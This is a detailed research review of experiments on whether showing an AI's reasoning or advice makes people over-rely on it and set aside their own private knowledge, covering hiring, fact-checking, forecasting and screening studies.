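Visible reasoning probably makes people slightly more likely to set aside what only they know. The main evidence is a hiring experiment with 752 people, which Chen, Gao and Liang describe in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. People who saw an AI's reasoning agreed with its recommendations more often, even when they knew the AI lacked a fact they had. They also gained less from having that fact. But the largest difference was about two thirds of a decision in 20, and part of it may not come from neglected knowledge.

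Unique human knowledge is information relevant to a decision that the person has and the AI system lacks. For example, a manager may have met a job candidate, or a doctor may have noticed that a patient is hiding something. In fact-checking, people could catch a wrong verdict by reading a source or spotting a contradiction. But when an AI lacks a relevant fact, every step of its argument can be correct and the decision still wrong, so checking the steps wouldn't expose the mistake. The person has to remember what they know and give it enough weight to override an argument that looks fine.

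### A hiring game with a private score

Participants recruited through Prolific played hiring managers. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education and another for experience. A third score, "personality fit", which the AI was not given, represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate in person.

Participants had to work out from ten past decisions what kind of candidate the employer hires. Behind those decisions was a logistic model, a formula that turns a weighted sum of scores into a probability:

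probability of hiring = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* + education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × fit))

The constant *c*, which the paper doesn't state, sets how selective the employer is. Fit has the largest weight, with each extra point multiplying the odds of hiring by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

Suppose *c* is set so that a candidate who scores 3 on education, experience and fit has a 50% chance of getting the job. A candidate with education 1 and experience 3 then has a 12% chance if their fit is 3, and a 73% chance if it is 5. An AI that is given only education and experience has to make the same recommendation in both cases.

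The past cases contain a clue that something is missing. In the paper's list, two candidates both scored 3 for education and 2 for experience, but the employer hired only one. The employer also hired someone who scored 4 for education and 2 for experience, yet rejected two people with the same education score and more experience. Only the fit score or the element of chance in the formula can explain these decisions.

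The game had two phases of 20 candidates each:

- In Phase I, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did.
- Before Phase II, the researchers told participants that the AI lacked the fit score. They also trained participants again on the same ten cases, now with the fit scores visible. Participants then judged 20 more candidates using all three scores.

Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score but less accurate than people with it. Relying on the AI was therefore a good policy in Phase I but a worse one in Phase II.

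For each candidate, participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final. They never learned which of their decisions were correct.

The recommendations came from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group (250 people) saw only a loading animation with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The brief-reasoning group (250) read one paragraph supporting the recommendation. The extensive-reasoning group (252) read three paragraphs, each with a different argument for it. In the paper's example, the brief text has about 60 words and the extensive one about 180.

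Showing the text word by word was meant to make sure people read it, but the words appeared at 20 per second, around five times as fast as most adults read. Some participants may have gone back over the finished text, while others may have noticed little more than that the AI gave reasons.

### More agreement in both phases

The table gives the share of final decisions that matched the AI's recommendation, and the changes from Phase I to Phase II in percentage points.

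| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the fit score | Agreement with the fit score | Fall in agreement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 8.7 | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 9.0 | 15.0 |

In Phase II, agreement was 4.0 percentage points higher with brief reasoning and 4.4 points higher with extensive reasoning than with none (p < .001 for both). The larger increase amounts to agreement on nearly one more candidate in 20. In Phase I, the increases were 1.3 points (p = .053) and 2.0 points (p = .005). Chen and colleagues call the higher agreement a rise in trust, but they gave their only trust questionnaire before the task.

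People in every group used what they knew. Once they had the fit score, they disagreed with the AI more often, and their accuracy rose by at least 15 points, or three more correct decisions in 20. Some of that rise could come from practice or the second training session, since everyone went through the phases in the same order. "Crowds out" in the paper's title therefore refers to a reduction in the gain, most of which remained.

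The gain was 3.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning than with none (p = .002), a difference of 0.64 decisions in 20. With brief reasoning, it was 2.0 points smaller than with none (p = .042), or 0.4 decisions. A rough 95% interval for the larger difference, calculated from its p-value, is 1.2 to 5.2 points, or about a quarter of a decision to one decision in 20. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment yet.

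Extensive reasoning removed about the same share of people's disagreement with the AI whether or not they had private knowledge. The share was 18% in Phase I, when they had none, and 19% in Phase II, when they did. Agreement rose more in Phase II (4.4 points, compared with 2.0 in Phase I) because there was more disagreement to begin with. Without reasoning, people disagreed with the AI on 11.3% of candidates in Phase I and 22.7% in Phase II. Brief reasoning removed 12% of the disagreement in Phase I and 18% in Phase II, though the Phase I figure is very imprecise.

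The agreement figures are much the same as we would expect if people had given the AI's opinion a little more weight every time, whatever else they knew. So they aren't evidence that reasoning made people discount the fit score in particular. Giving the AI more weight would be harmless or useful in Phase I, but harmful in Phase II because the AI's judgment was now the weaker one.

Earlier work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong on people with private information suggests a similar pattern for algorithmic advice in general. According to the summary in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), people combine their own judgment with the algorithm's, but rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. If visible reasoning simply leads people to give the AI's advice more weight, it worsens the overreliance and reduces the underreliance.

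### Splitting the 3.2 points

The gain is accuracy in Phase II minus accuracy in Phase I. Reasoning can shrink it by lowering accuracy in Phase II, which would be a real loss of human knowledge. It can also shrink it by *raising* accuracy in Phase I, when nobody had any private knowledge to lose. The 3.2 points are the sum of these two effects:

3.2 = fall in Phase II accuracy + rise in Phase I accuracy

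The paper's text gives the gains in accuracy but not the levels behind them. Its conclusion mentions "modest accuracy gains" from reasoning when people and the AI had the same information, so at least some of the 3.2 points seems to come from Phase I. The example below shows why this matters, using the paper's gains and an invented starting level of 60%.

| Case | Phase I accuracy | Phase II accuracy | Gain |
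|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 60.0% | 78.2% | 18.2 |
| Extensive reasoning only lowers Phase II accuracy | 60.0% | 75.0% | 15.0 |
| Extensive reasoning does some of each | 62.0% | 77.0% | 15.0 |
| Extensive reasoning only raises Phase I accuracy | 63.2% | 78.2% | 15.0 |

In the bottom row, people who see the reasoning decide better in Phase I than people who don't, and equally well in Phase II. The gain from private knowledge is 3.2 points smaller even though the reasoning does no harm.

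The agreement rates make that row unlikely. Suppose reasoning only moved people towards the AI's recommendation. Each decision is to hire or not, so a person who switches to the recommendation becomes correct if the AI is right and incorrect if it is wrong. Agreement in Phase I rose by 2.0 points, so accuracy can have risen by at most 2.0 points, and only if the AI was right about every candidate on whom people switched. That leaves at least 1.2 points for Phase II, or about a quarter of a decision in 20.

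The AI was surely wrong sometimes. If it was right about 70% of the Phase I candidates on whom reasoning changed people's decisions, accuracy rose by 2.0 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8 points. The loss in Phase II was then 2.4 points, or about half a decision in 20. This is a better guess than the minimum, but the 70% is an assumption.

Reasoning may have done no harm in Phase II, but only if it made people better at rejecting the AI's mistakes in Phase I as well as more willing to accept its correct advice, which can't be ruled out. The 1.2-point minimum is also subject to sampling error, and an interval around it could reach zero. Comparing the groups' final accuracy in Phase II would be the obvious check, but for accuracy, the paper's text reports significance tests only of the gain.

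If accuracy in Phase II fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points, most of the added agreement there was overreliance. Agreement rose by 4.4 points, and 2.8 to 3.8 of those points must have been agreement with wrong recommendations. The rest was agreement with correct recommendations that people would otherwise have rejected.

Whether people would be better off without the reasoning then depends on how often they know something that the AI doesn't. With the estimate of a 0.8-point rise when they have no private knowledge and a 2.4-point loss when they do, showing the reasoning does more harm than good once they have such knowledge in more than a quarter of their decisions. With the most favourable split, a 2.0-point rise and a 1.2-point loss, the threshold is about 63%. A recruiter who interviews everyone would be above both thresholds, while someone sorting through applications from strangers might be below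 both.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

The agreement rate includes candidates on whom the person and the AI agreed from the start, so it can make the influence of reasoning look smaller than it was.

Suppose that people's first decisions matched the AI's for 70% of the Phase II candidates, and that nobody abandoned a decision with which the AI agreed. To reach 77.3% final agreement, the group without reasoning would have switched to the AI's decision on 24% of the candidates where they first disagreed with it. The extensive-reasoning group would have switched on 39% to reach 81.7%. If first decisions matched for 60% of candidates, the figures would be 43% and 54%. Under either assumption, people who disagreed with the AI switched noticeably more often when they saw its reasoning, although overall agreement was only 4.4 points higher.

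Chen and colleagues report agreement rates for final decisions, but they also recorded everyone's first decisions, so they have the data to calculate the real switching rates.

The first decisions could also show whether reading the AI's reasoning gradually changed how people judged candidates. By the start of Phase II, people in the reasoning groups had seen 20 texts that compared candidates with past ones by education and experience. Some may have learned to judge candidates that way themselves. They would then have given the fit score too little weight even before seeing the AI's advice, and asking for a decision first wouldn't have prevented this. If this happened, first decisions in Phase II would be less accurate in the reasoning groups than in the group that saw no reasoning.

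High agreement isn't proof of undue deference either. If all 125 combinations of scores were equally common and the employer hired everyone whose weighted sum was above the midpoint, a person could apply this rule perfectly and still often agree with an AI that applied the correct weights to education and experience alone. Going through every combination shows that the two would agree about roughly three quarters of the candidates. That is only a little below the 77.3% agreement in the group without reasoning, even though the person makes full use of the private score.

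Real participants had only ten cases to learn from, so they may well have overridden the AI on the wrong candidates. An average agreement rate can't show whether they did.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) sets out a more direct way to measure whether people use a piece of information. The method calculates how much better an ideal decision-maker who knows what people decided would do if also given that information. If people have already used the information well, their decisions reflect it and the improvement is small, so a large improvement means they left it unused.

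In one test of this method, people decided first without help and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible value of the information, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and their decisions with AI help about 30%. Seeing the prediction did not lead people to make more use of the other information in front of them.

Applied to the hiring game, the method would measure how much the fit score could still improve each group's final decisions in Phase II. If visible reasoning leads people to set aside that score, the possible improvement should be larger in the groups that saw reasoning. Unlike the difference in accuracy gains, this measure wouldn't depend on what happened in Phase I.

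### A text written to support the decision

People argue for showing reasoning partly because it contains doubts and corrections. Chen and colleagues make this point in their introduction, where they describe the reasoning of language models as full of self-checks and signs of inconsistency and uncertainty, and as not designed to persuade. But the participants in their study didn't see that kind of reasoning.

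Gemini's original reasoning was too long for the task, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", written in the first person as though the writer were still working out the answer. For the brief version, they asked for the "first minimal-viable reasoning" and ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". Both versions have the form of reasoning summaries but argue for only one side, like the explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

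In the paper's example, a candidate has education 1 and experience 3. According to the brief text, this candidate shouldn't get the job because the employer once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. The extensive text adds that the employer has hired people with education 1 only when their experience was 5. That is true, but it is based on a single hire, the only person with education 1 among the ten cases.

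Neither version mentions the two identical candidates with opposite outcomes, the clearest evidence in the list that education and experience don't fully determine who gets hired. A participant who saw that pair in the AI's reasoning might have trusted the fit score more. The paper doesn't print Gemini's original reasoning for this candidate, so readers can't tell whether the rewriting removed a mention of the pair.

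Doubts of this kind could affect agreement as much as one-sided reasoning does. In the fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues, adding one sentence of doubt lowered acceptance of the chatbot's answer by 7 points. In the hiring game, one-sided reasoning raised agreement by about 4 points. Reasoning that kept the expressions of doubt might have raised agreement less, or even lowered it.

Chen and colleagues describe their shortened text as a replica of the summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini show. That description is fair for length. Whether the commercial summaries are also as one-sided depends on how many of the model's doubts they keep. A summary that drops them all may well have the effect this study found.

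The text also gave participants no new facts, since they already had the candidate's scores and the ten past cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes valuing an explanation by the useful information it adds to what people's decisions already reflect. In its medical example, which used simulated biopsy decisions, the underlying data had considerable value of this kind, but the explanations alone had little. By that standard, the reasoning in the hiring game had almost no value for an ideal decision-maker.

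It could still help real people by showing them how to compare a candidate with past ones, which may partly explain why accuracy rose in Phase I. But the demonstration covered only the two scores the AI could see.

### Explanations the experiment rules out

The design excludes several other causes of the increase in agreement, which makes it stronger than most of the experiments on trust.

The researchers told participants before Phase II that the AI didn't have the fit score, so participants can't have overestimated it by assuming it had all the facts. Participants had also just committed to a decision that could earn them money, so they didn't accept the AI's advice for lack of a view of their own. However, they could change that decision without penalty, and some may have done so to hedge. Someone who is unsure can choose "hire" first and "don't hire" afterwards, which guarantees payment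 for one of the two. All three groups had this option.

Waiting can't explain the effect of brief reasoning either. The loading animation ran for as long as the brief text took to appear, so both groups waited equally long. The extensive text took longer, about nine seconds in the printed example compared with three for the brief text, but agreement was almost the same with extensive and brief reasoning. The experiment with the five-second "thinking" panels had no control for waiting time.

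That result also helps show the effect of length, which the LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues couldn't isolate. In the hiring game, the brief and extensive texts made the same recommendation, and in the printed example the brief text is word for word the opening and closing of the extensive one. The extensive text added two arguments and was three times as long, and it raised agreement in Phase II by 0.4 points. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it gives no sign that a longer text is much more persuasive. It also suggests that shortening a one-sided text won't stop it from swaying people.

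### From a score to real knowledge

Chen and colleagues name three limits of their study. The task was artificial, built on a known formula. The participants weren't experts making real decisions in their own field, and they couldn't talk to the AI.

About 61% of the participants had some hiring experience, but it can't have helped much with an invented formula. Real experts might be harder to sway because they are more confident in what they know, or easier to sway if the AI's reasoning uses the technical language of their field. The researchers consider both possible, and their data don't support one over the other.

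The lack of conversation may matter more. A manager using a chatbot can tell it that the candidate was rude to the receptionist, and the AI then has that information too. In the hiring game, people could only accept the recommendation or overrule it. The researchers suggest testing systems in which users can interrupt the reasoning to ask about a factor they know of, or in which the AI asks them what they know before it decides. They point out that this works only if people realise they have relevant knowledge and can put it into words.

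The study's definition of unique human knowledge includes tacit knowledge, which people have without being able to state it fully. Participants in the hiring game didn't have that difficulty with the fit score, which was a number on the same scale as the others. A training session and ten past cases also showed them how much it counted. An impression from an interview comes without a number or a guide to how much it should count, and people may give it up more easily when an AI presents three tidy arguments against it. If so, the experiment underestimates how readily people set aside what only they know.

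Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to show that people have any unique knowledge to set aside. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests a test. Researchers can calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the AI's information alone, and then with people's own decisions added. If the decisions improve the result, people must know something that the AI doesn't. The hiring game didn't need this test because its researchers had created the private knowledge themselves.

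The hiring game's designers had also made sure that participants' private knowledge was accurate and outweighed anything the AI could see. What people believe they know is often less reliable. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one participant misremembered the Alcatraz tour, and being swayed by the AI's reasoning would have corrected the mistake. Because the hiring game contained no false private knowledge, it can't show whether visible reasoning makes people give up false beliefs as readily as true ones.

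## How much of the lost human contribution comes from AI advice itself?

AI advice can lead people to check less and to make poor use of what only they know, even when it comes without reasoning. Visible reasoning adds to the loss in some experiments, but they don't show how much of the total it causes. The experiment that comes closest to showing this had people screen health projects with no AI, with bare AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a written justification. The bare recommendations improved people's decisions. Adding justifications made people follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions further.

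### Three losses under one name

Researchers use "crowding out" for three different losses:

- People leave private knowledge unused. A shop manager knows that a festival is coming but still orders the quantity that the software suggests.
- People withhold effort. A fact-checker who has seen the AI's verdict doesn't open the source.
- People don't contribute to shared sources. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't post the question on a public forum, so nobody writes an answer there for others to find.

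To test whether visible reasoning causes any of these losses, researchers must give everyone the same advice and vary only the text that comes with it. Chen, Gao and Liang did this for private knowledge in their hiring experiment, and several other groups have done it for effort. The evidence on public contributions concerns the availability of AI answers, whether or not they come with reasoning.

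### A fixed weight on the algorithm's advice

People can fail to use their private knowledge even when no one argues them out of it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights each time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. The paper calls this "naïve advice weighting".

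Suppose the shop's software forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. The manager guesses 120 for the first, an ordinary product, for no particular reason, and the shop sells 100. Festival visitors buy the second product, so the manager forecasts 200 for it because of the festival, and the shop sells 200.

| Weight on the software | Forecast, ordinary product | Error | Forecast, festival product | Error |
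|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 102 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 50% | 110 | 10 | 150 | 50 |
| 10% | 118 | 18 | 190 | 10 |

The manager should follow the software completely for the ordinary product and ignore it for the other, so no single weight on its advice works for both.

If a persuasive justification raised the manager's weight on the software from 50% to 60%, the error on the ordinary product would fall from 10 to 8, and the error on the festival product would rise from 50 to 60. But 50 of those 60 would come from the manager's habit of averaging, which existed before the manager read any justification. The proportions are invented, but visible reasoning can have a real effect and still cause only a small part of the total loss.

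In the first of three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a fixed weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, participants could see what information the algorithm used, though not necessarily how it worked ("feature transparency"), and this cut the error by 25%. The third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards using their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. The shop manager, for example, would start from 100 and ask how much the festival adds. Steering people this way cut the error by 34%.

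These experiments suggest that text about an AI system can help people use their private knowledge if it tells them what the system has left out. However, they tested lists of inputs, not the reasoning that chatbots display. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) also describes an experiment in which explanations complemented people's private information and made their decisions more accurate. Participants undervalued these explanations, so people may not ask for them even when they would help.

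### Less checking, yet too little weight on the AI

The most detailed evidence on effort comes from a fact-checking experiment in which the AI showed a single number and no reasoning. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, last revised August 2026) recruited Americans through Prolific and aimed to match the adult population in sex, age and ethnicity. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. In the second, 2,000 other people each judged 40.

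The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would label each statement "true" rather than "false". They then adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given 80% were true. Participants saw the statement, the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and used a slider to give their own probability that the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. After each statement, they learned the right answer.

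The researchers measured effort by how long participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked the Google link, and whether they reported using an outside source. In the second stage, everyone judged some statements with the AI's probability and some without it.

| | AI's probability hidden | AI's probability shown |
|---|---|---|
| Used an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Clicked the Google link | 41.8% | 37.2% |
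| Time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Effort fell by 8% to 11%, depending on the measure, and people became more accurate. They saved time mostly on statements where the AI was confident. They spent about 7 seconds less on a statement when they saw a probability above 75%, but only one second less when it was between 25% and 75%.

Checking less when the AI is confident is reasonable, because a search is then less likely to change the answer. It also did little harm to what people learned on their own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, across all statements, seeing the AI's probability hardly changed how often participants would have been right using only their own information. This rate fell noticeably, by 2.7 percentage points, only for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

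When the AI was confident, participants did worse than if they had followed it, so they were not simply leaving the work to it. For statements it gave about an 81% probability of being true, always answering "true" would have been correct 81% of the time, while participants were correct about 79% of the time. At 24%, always answering "false" would have been correct 76% of the time, and participants were correct 73% of the time. They did better than the AI only when it was unsure. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were correct 62% of the time.

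People can put in less effort and still give the AI too little weight, because gathering information and weighing it are separate steps. Someone who sees that the AI rates a statement 80% likely to be true may decide it isn't worth looking up. They may then remember something that seems to contradict the statement and trust that memory more than they should.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model to the answers. It multiplies the odds from the AI by the odds from the person's own information, after raising each to a power that represents its weight. If the two sources are independent, both powers should be 1. The estimates were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for people's own information.

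Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, that the AI's odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "true", and that the person's own information gives odds of 3 to 1 against:

- With the correct weights, the odds are 4 / 3, or about 1.33 to 1 in favour. The statement is 57% likely to be true.
- With the participants' weights, the odds are 4^0.8 / 3^1.6, or about 0.52 to 1. The person puts the chance at 34% and answers "false".

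Overconfidence caused most of the lost accuracy. In a more flexible version of the analysis, weighing the evidence perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have gained 1.7 of those points, and correcting their neglect of the AI only 0.1. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. But the raw answers also show overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

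### Over-trust is not the whole story

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people would have done better if they had moved towards the AI's prediction whenever it was confident. Reasoning text that led them to give those confident predictions more weight might therefore have made them more accurate, whereas the pessimistic view is that fluent reasoning does harm by making people trust AI more.

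Visible reasoning could also do harm when the AI is unsure. A language model can justify a statement it rates 55% likely as fluently as one it rates 95% likely. At 55%, people do better relying on what they find out for themselves, but a persuasive argument could discourage them from looking. The experiment didn't test this, because participants never saw any reasoning.

The finding also doesn't mean that overreliance is rare. A person can give the advice too little weight overall and still accept most of its mistakes. In an invented example, an AI gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a person accepts 90 of the right answers and three of the five wrong ones. Accepting 60% of the wrong advice looks like serious overreliance, but the person makes 92 correct decisions, three fewer than if they had accepted everything. High acceptance of wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that people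 would do better by trusting the AI less.

Professionals can also under-respond to AI advice, though for a different reason. In Peter Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI beat about three quarters of them at reading chest X-rays, but seeing its assessments didn't make them more accurate on average. They judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight.

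The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's assessment as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. When the AI's assessment was uncertain, seeing it made them less accurate. To combine advice with private knowledge correctly, people have to know how much of the advice rests on facts they have already counted.

Under-response reduces accuracy more as AI systems improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search and no human involved. They predict 83.0% accuracy if people saw the model's probabilities and made the final decisions. This prediction assumes that people still respond to an AI's probability as they did in 2024, before many of them had used a reasoning model.

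### The same advice with and without a justification

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) compared screening competition entries without AI, with AI advice alone, and with AI advice plus a justification. This separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the justification. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, on its 2024 competition for global health equity.

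The screeners were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 outside volunteers. They decided which of 48 real submissions should advance to the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning screeners could settle them by checking facts, and others depended on personal judgment. Bare advice showed screeners only whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing a submission, while "narrative" advice also included its rationale.

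Screeners who saw AI advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those who saw none. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or based a failure on objective criteria. But when GPT-4 recommended failure on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if they saw the rationale. This held for both experts and volunteers.

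The rationale's effect on subjective criteria is troubling because people's own impressions should count most there. Screeners also have the least to check a rationale against on these criteria. A claim that a project lacks originality is harder to test than a claim that it has no budget, and a screener with only a vague impression of the project may defer to a well-written rationale.

More compliance isn't necessarily a loss, since the recommendations may have been good. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper by the same team, reports the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners who received AI advice, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI. The rationales raised compliance further but did not make the decisions any better.

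The 2026 version of the study is less favourable to rationales. According to the summary in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), bare recommendations improved decisions compared with human screening alone, but recommendations with a rationale did not. The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because "did not improve" may mean only that the improvement was too small or uncertain to be statistically significant. In both versions, people followed the AI more often when it gave a rationale, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations.

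Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the 2026 version of the paper, screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. They made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The paper attributes this to narratives "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

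If that account is right, the lost human contribution in this case consisted of overrides that the rationale prevented, and the advice itself was not the problem. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendations still overruled it often enough, and on the right submissions, to do better than people without the AI. In the demand-forecasting experiments, by contrast, people misused their private knowledge even though they were shown no justification.

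A rejection counted as wrong if an independent panel of experts would have let the project through. The findings on quality depend on that panel's judgment, because nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. If the panel shared some of GPT-4's preferences, the AI's advice would look better than it was.

The screeners' mouse movements complicate the claim about verification. In the first version of the study, when the AI recommended failing a project on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if they could read a rationale. Close reading may have exposed weak arguments, as the hopeful view of visible reasoning predicts. Or screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find reasons to overrule the AI. The researchers didn't control how much anyone clicked, so either explanation is possible.

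Other experiments that varied the text show more directly that people look less at the underlying material when they have an explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI system's advice on a hospital's shift plan. When an explanation was on the screen, people looked more at it and less at the plan. Explanations also seem to have replaced some of the reading in the Copenhagen fact-checking experiment.

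Decisions didn't measurably change in either case. The explanation didn't significantly alter how much of the scheduling advice people accepted or how confident they were. As with the drop in searching that Agarwal and colleagues found, people put in less effort with little visible harm. The harm might appear in cases that are rare in experiments, such as a plan with a serious flaw that the explanation doesn't mention.

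### After the AI is taken away

Reduced effort would matter less if people learned something from the AI that they could use without it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AI*, an ICWSM conference paper, by withdrawing the AI in the last phase of their experiment. Their 31 participants, mostly from universities, rated social media posts about climate change from −5 ("Not Credible") to +5 ("Completely Credible"). Each of the nine posts combined a map from a credible scientific institution with a misleading headline.

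| Phase (three posts each) | Average credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Before AI support | −1.20 |
| With AI support | −2.29 |
| After AI support | −1.98 |

In the middle phase, participants could see credibility ratings and explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini beside each post, and open a chatbot to ask for more. They became more sceptical (p < .01). After the researchers removed the AI, participants' scepticism fell slightly, but this drop could be due to chance (p = .18), and they remained more sceptical than at the start (p < .05).

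Liu and colleagues decline to call this better calibration, and the design supports their caution. Every post was misleading, so a person who had become suspicious of everything would score as well as one who had learned to spot misleading headlines. Participants' ratings also varied less from post to post after the first phase, which would be expected if they had started rating every post low. Including some accurate posts would have shown whether participants could tell them from misleading ones.

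Also, no group went through all three phases without AI. Practice alone could have made people more sceptical, or the posts in the later phases could have been less believable.

Participants' written reasons for their ratings bear more directly on crowding out. Prior knowledge was the most common reason at the start. With AI support, participants cited it less and evidence more, and both changes persisted afterwards. Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement in reasoning. It may well be one when a misleading headline appears above a scientific map, because looking at the map is better than relying on a general impression of climate science. But the shift would be a loss for someone who knows something relevant that isn't in the post.

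The AI's ratings and explanations always appeared together, so the change can't be traced to the explanations. A bare credibility rating might have made people just as sceptical. It seems less likely to have taught them to cite evidence, since it wouldn't have shown them any, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Questions that never reach a public site

The loss of contributions to shared sources is the hardest of the three losses to connect with visible reasoning. Posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. This is evidence about the availability of AI answers, since people who get a working answer in private have no reason to ask in public, whether or not the chatbot shows its reasoning. The decline also began before developers offered reasoning models in 2024, so those models' working text can't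 have started it, although ChatGPT's ordinary answers already contained explanations. To test whether visible reasoning makes a difference, researchers would have to show some users the reasoning and others only the answer, then count how often each group asked or answered questions in public. Visible reasoning could reduce public posting or increase it, because a user who sees signs of uncertainty in the reasoning might be more inclined to ask a person.

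## Which ways of showing reasoning keep people's own judgment in use?

No single format keeps people's own judgment in use on every task. A map of the AI's argument helped people catch wrong answers to hard text-based problems, but the same kind of map made them much worse at judging the AI on picture puzzles. Asking people for their own answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's, but visible reasoning can still sway them.

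### Finding the faulty step

A reader who suspects a mistake in an AI's reasoning still has to find it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people do this with six ways of laying out a solution. They recruited 50 students in university classes and had GPT-5 solve short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in each format:

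- **Direct answer:** The prompt didn't ask for any reasoning.
- **Plain steps:** The prompt told the model to think step by step.
- **Repeated attempts:** The model solved the problem five times, and the display showed how far the attempts agreed.
- **Plan first:** The model wrote a plan and then carried it out.
- **Sub-questions:** The model split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order.
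- **Template:** The model adapted a general method for that type of problem.

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Each participant checked one problem in every format and marked the faulty step, if they thought there was one.

| Format | Noticed an error in a flawed solution | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in a sound solution | Votes for most helpful format |
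|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% | 58% | 13% | 3 |
| Plain steps | 92% | 88% | 8% | 11 |
| Repeated attempts | 93% | 65% | 13% | 0 |
| Plan first | 96% | 50% | 19% | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 92% | 73% | 21% | 11 |
| Template | 96% | 44% | 17% | 7 |

Participants noticed more than nine in ten errors in every format, counting "I cannot determine" as noticing. Plain steps had the lowest detection rate, by only an answer or two, although Lim and colleagues write that plain steps best supported error detection. The advantage of plain steps was in locating errors. Participants found the faulty step 38 percentage points more often with plain steps than with a plan first (rough 95% interval, 14 to 61 points).

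The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Participants reported an error in two of 26 sound solutions with plain steps and in five of 24 with sub-questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two formats also covered different mixes of problems, because for general-knowledge problems the researchers planted errors only in the sub-question and template formats.

The study's design probably contributed to the high detection rates. Participants saw the same problem six times, sometimes with an error in the solution. Someone who has just read a correct solution can spot a changed number in the next version without following the reasoning. The solutions were also only about four steps long, and participants knew they were looking for errors. A chatbot user normally sees one version, often a longer one, and has no particular reason to suspect an error.

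### Text or a map of the argument

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each participant only one format to avoid the problem of repeated viewing. Their program uses GPT-5.4 to turn a rationale into a map. Boxes hold the premises and conclusions, shortened to a few words, and coloured lines show which boxes support or oppose which others. Readers can open and close branches or hover over a box to see the full sentence. Like the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, the map can include objections.

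The researchers recruited 204 people through Prolific. About half saw maps and the rest saw text with the same content, arranged under headings and bullet points. Some participants solved logic problems in words, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park from a list of their movements. Others solved picture puzzles by finding the missing picture in a grid of patterns. Everyone answered 15 questions. After each first answer, they saw a rationale and could change their answer. The AI was wrong on five questions.

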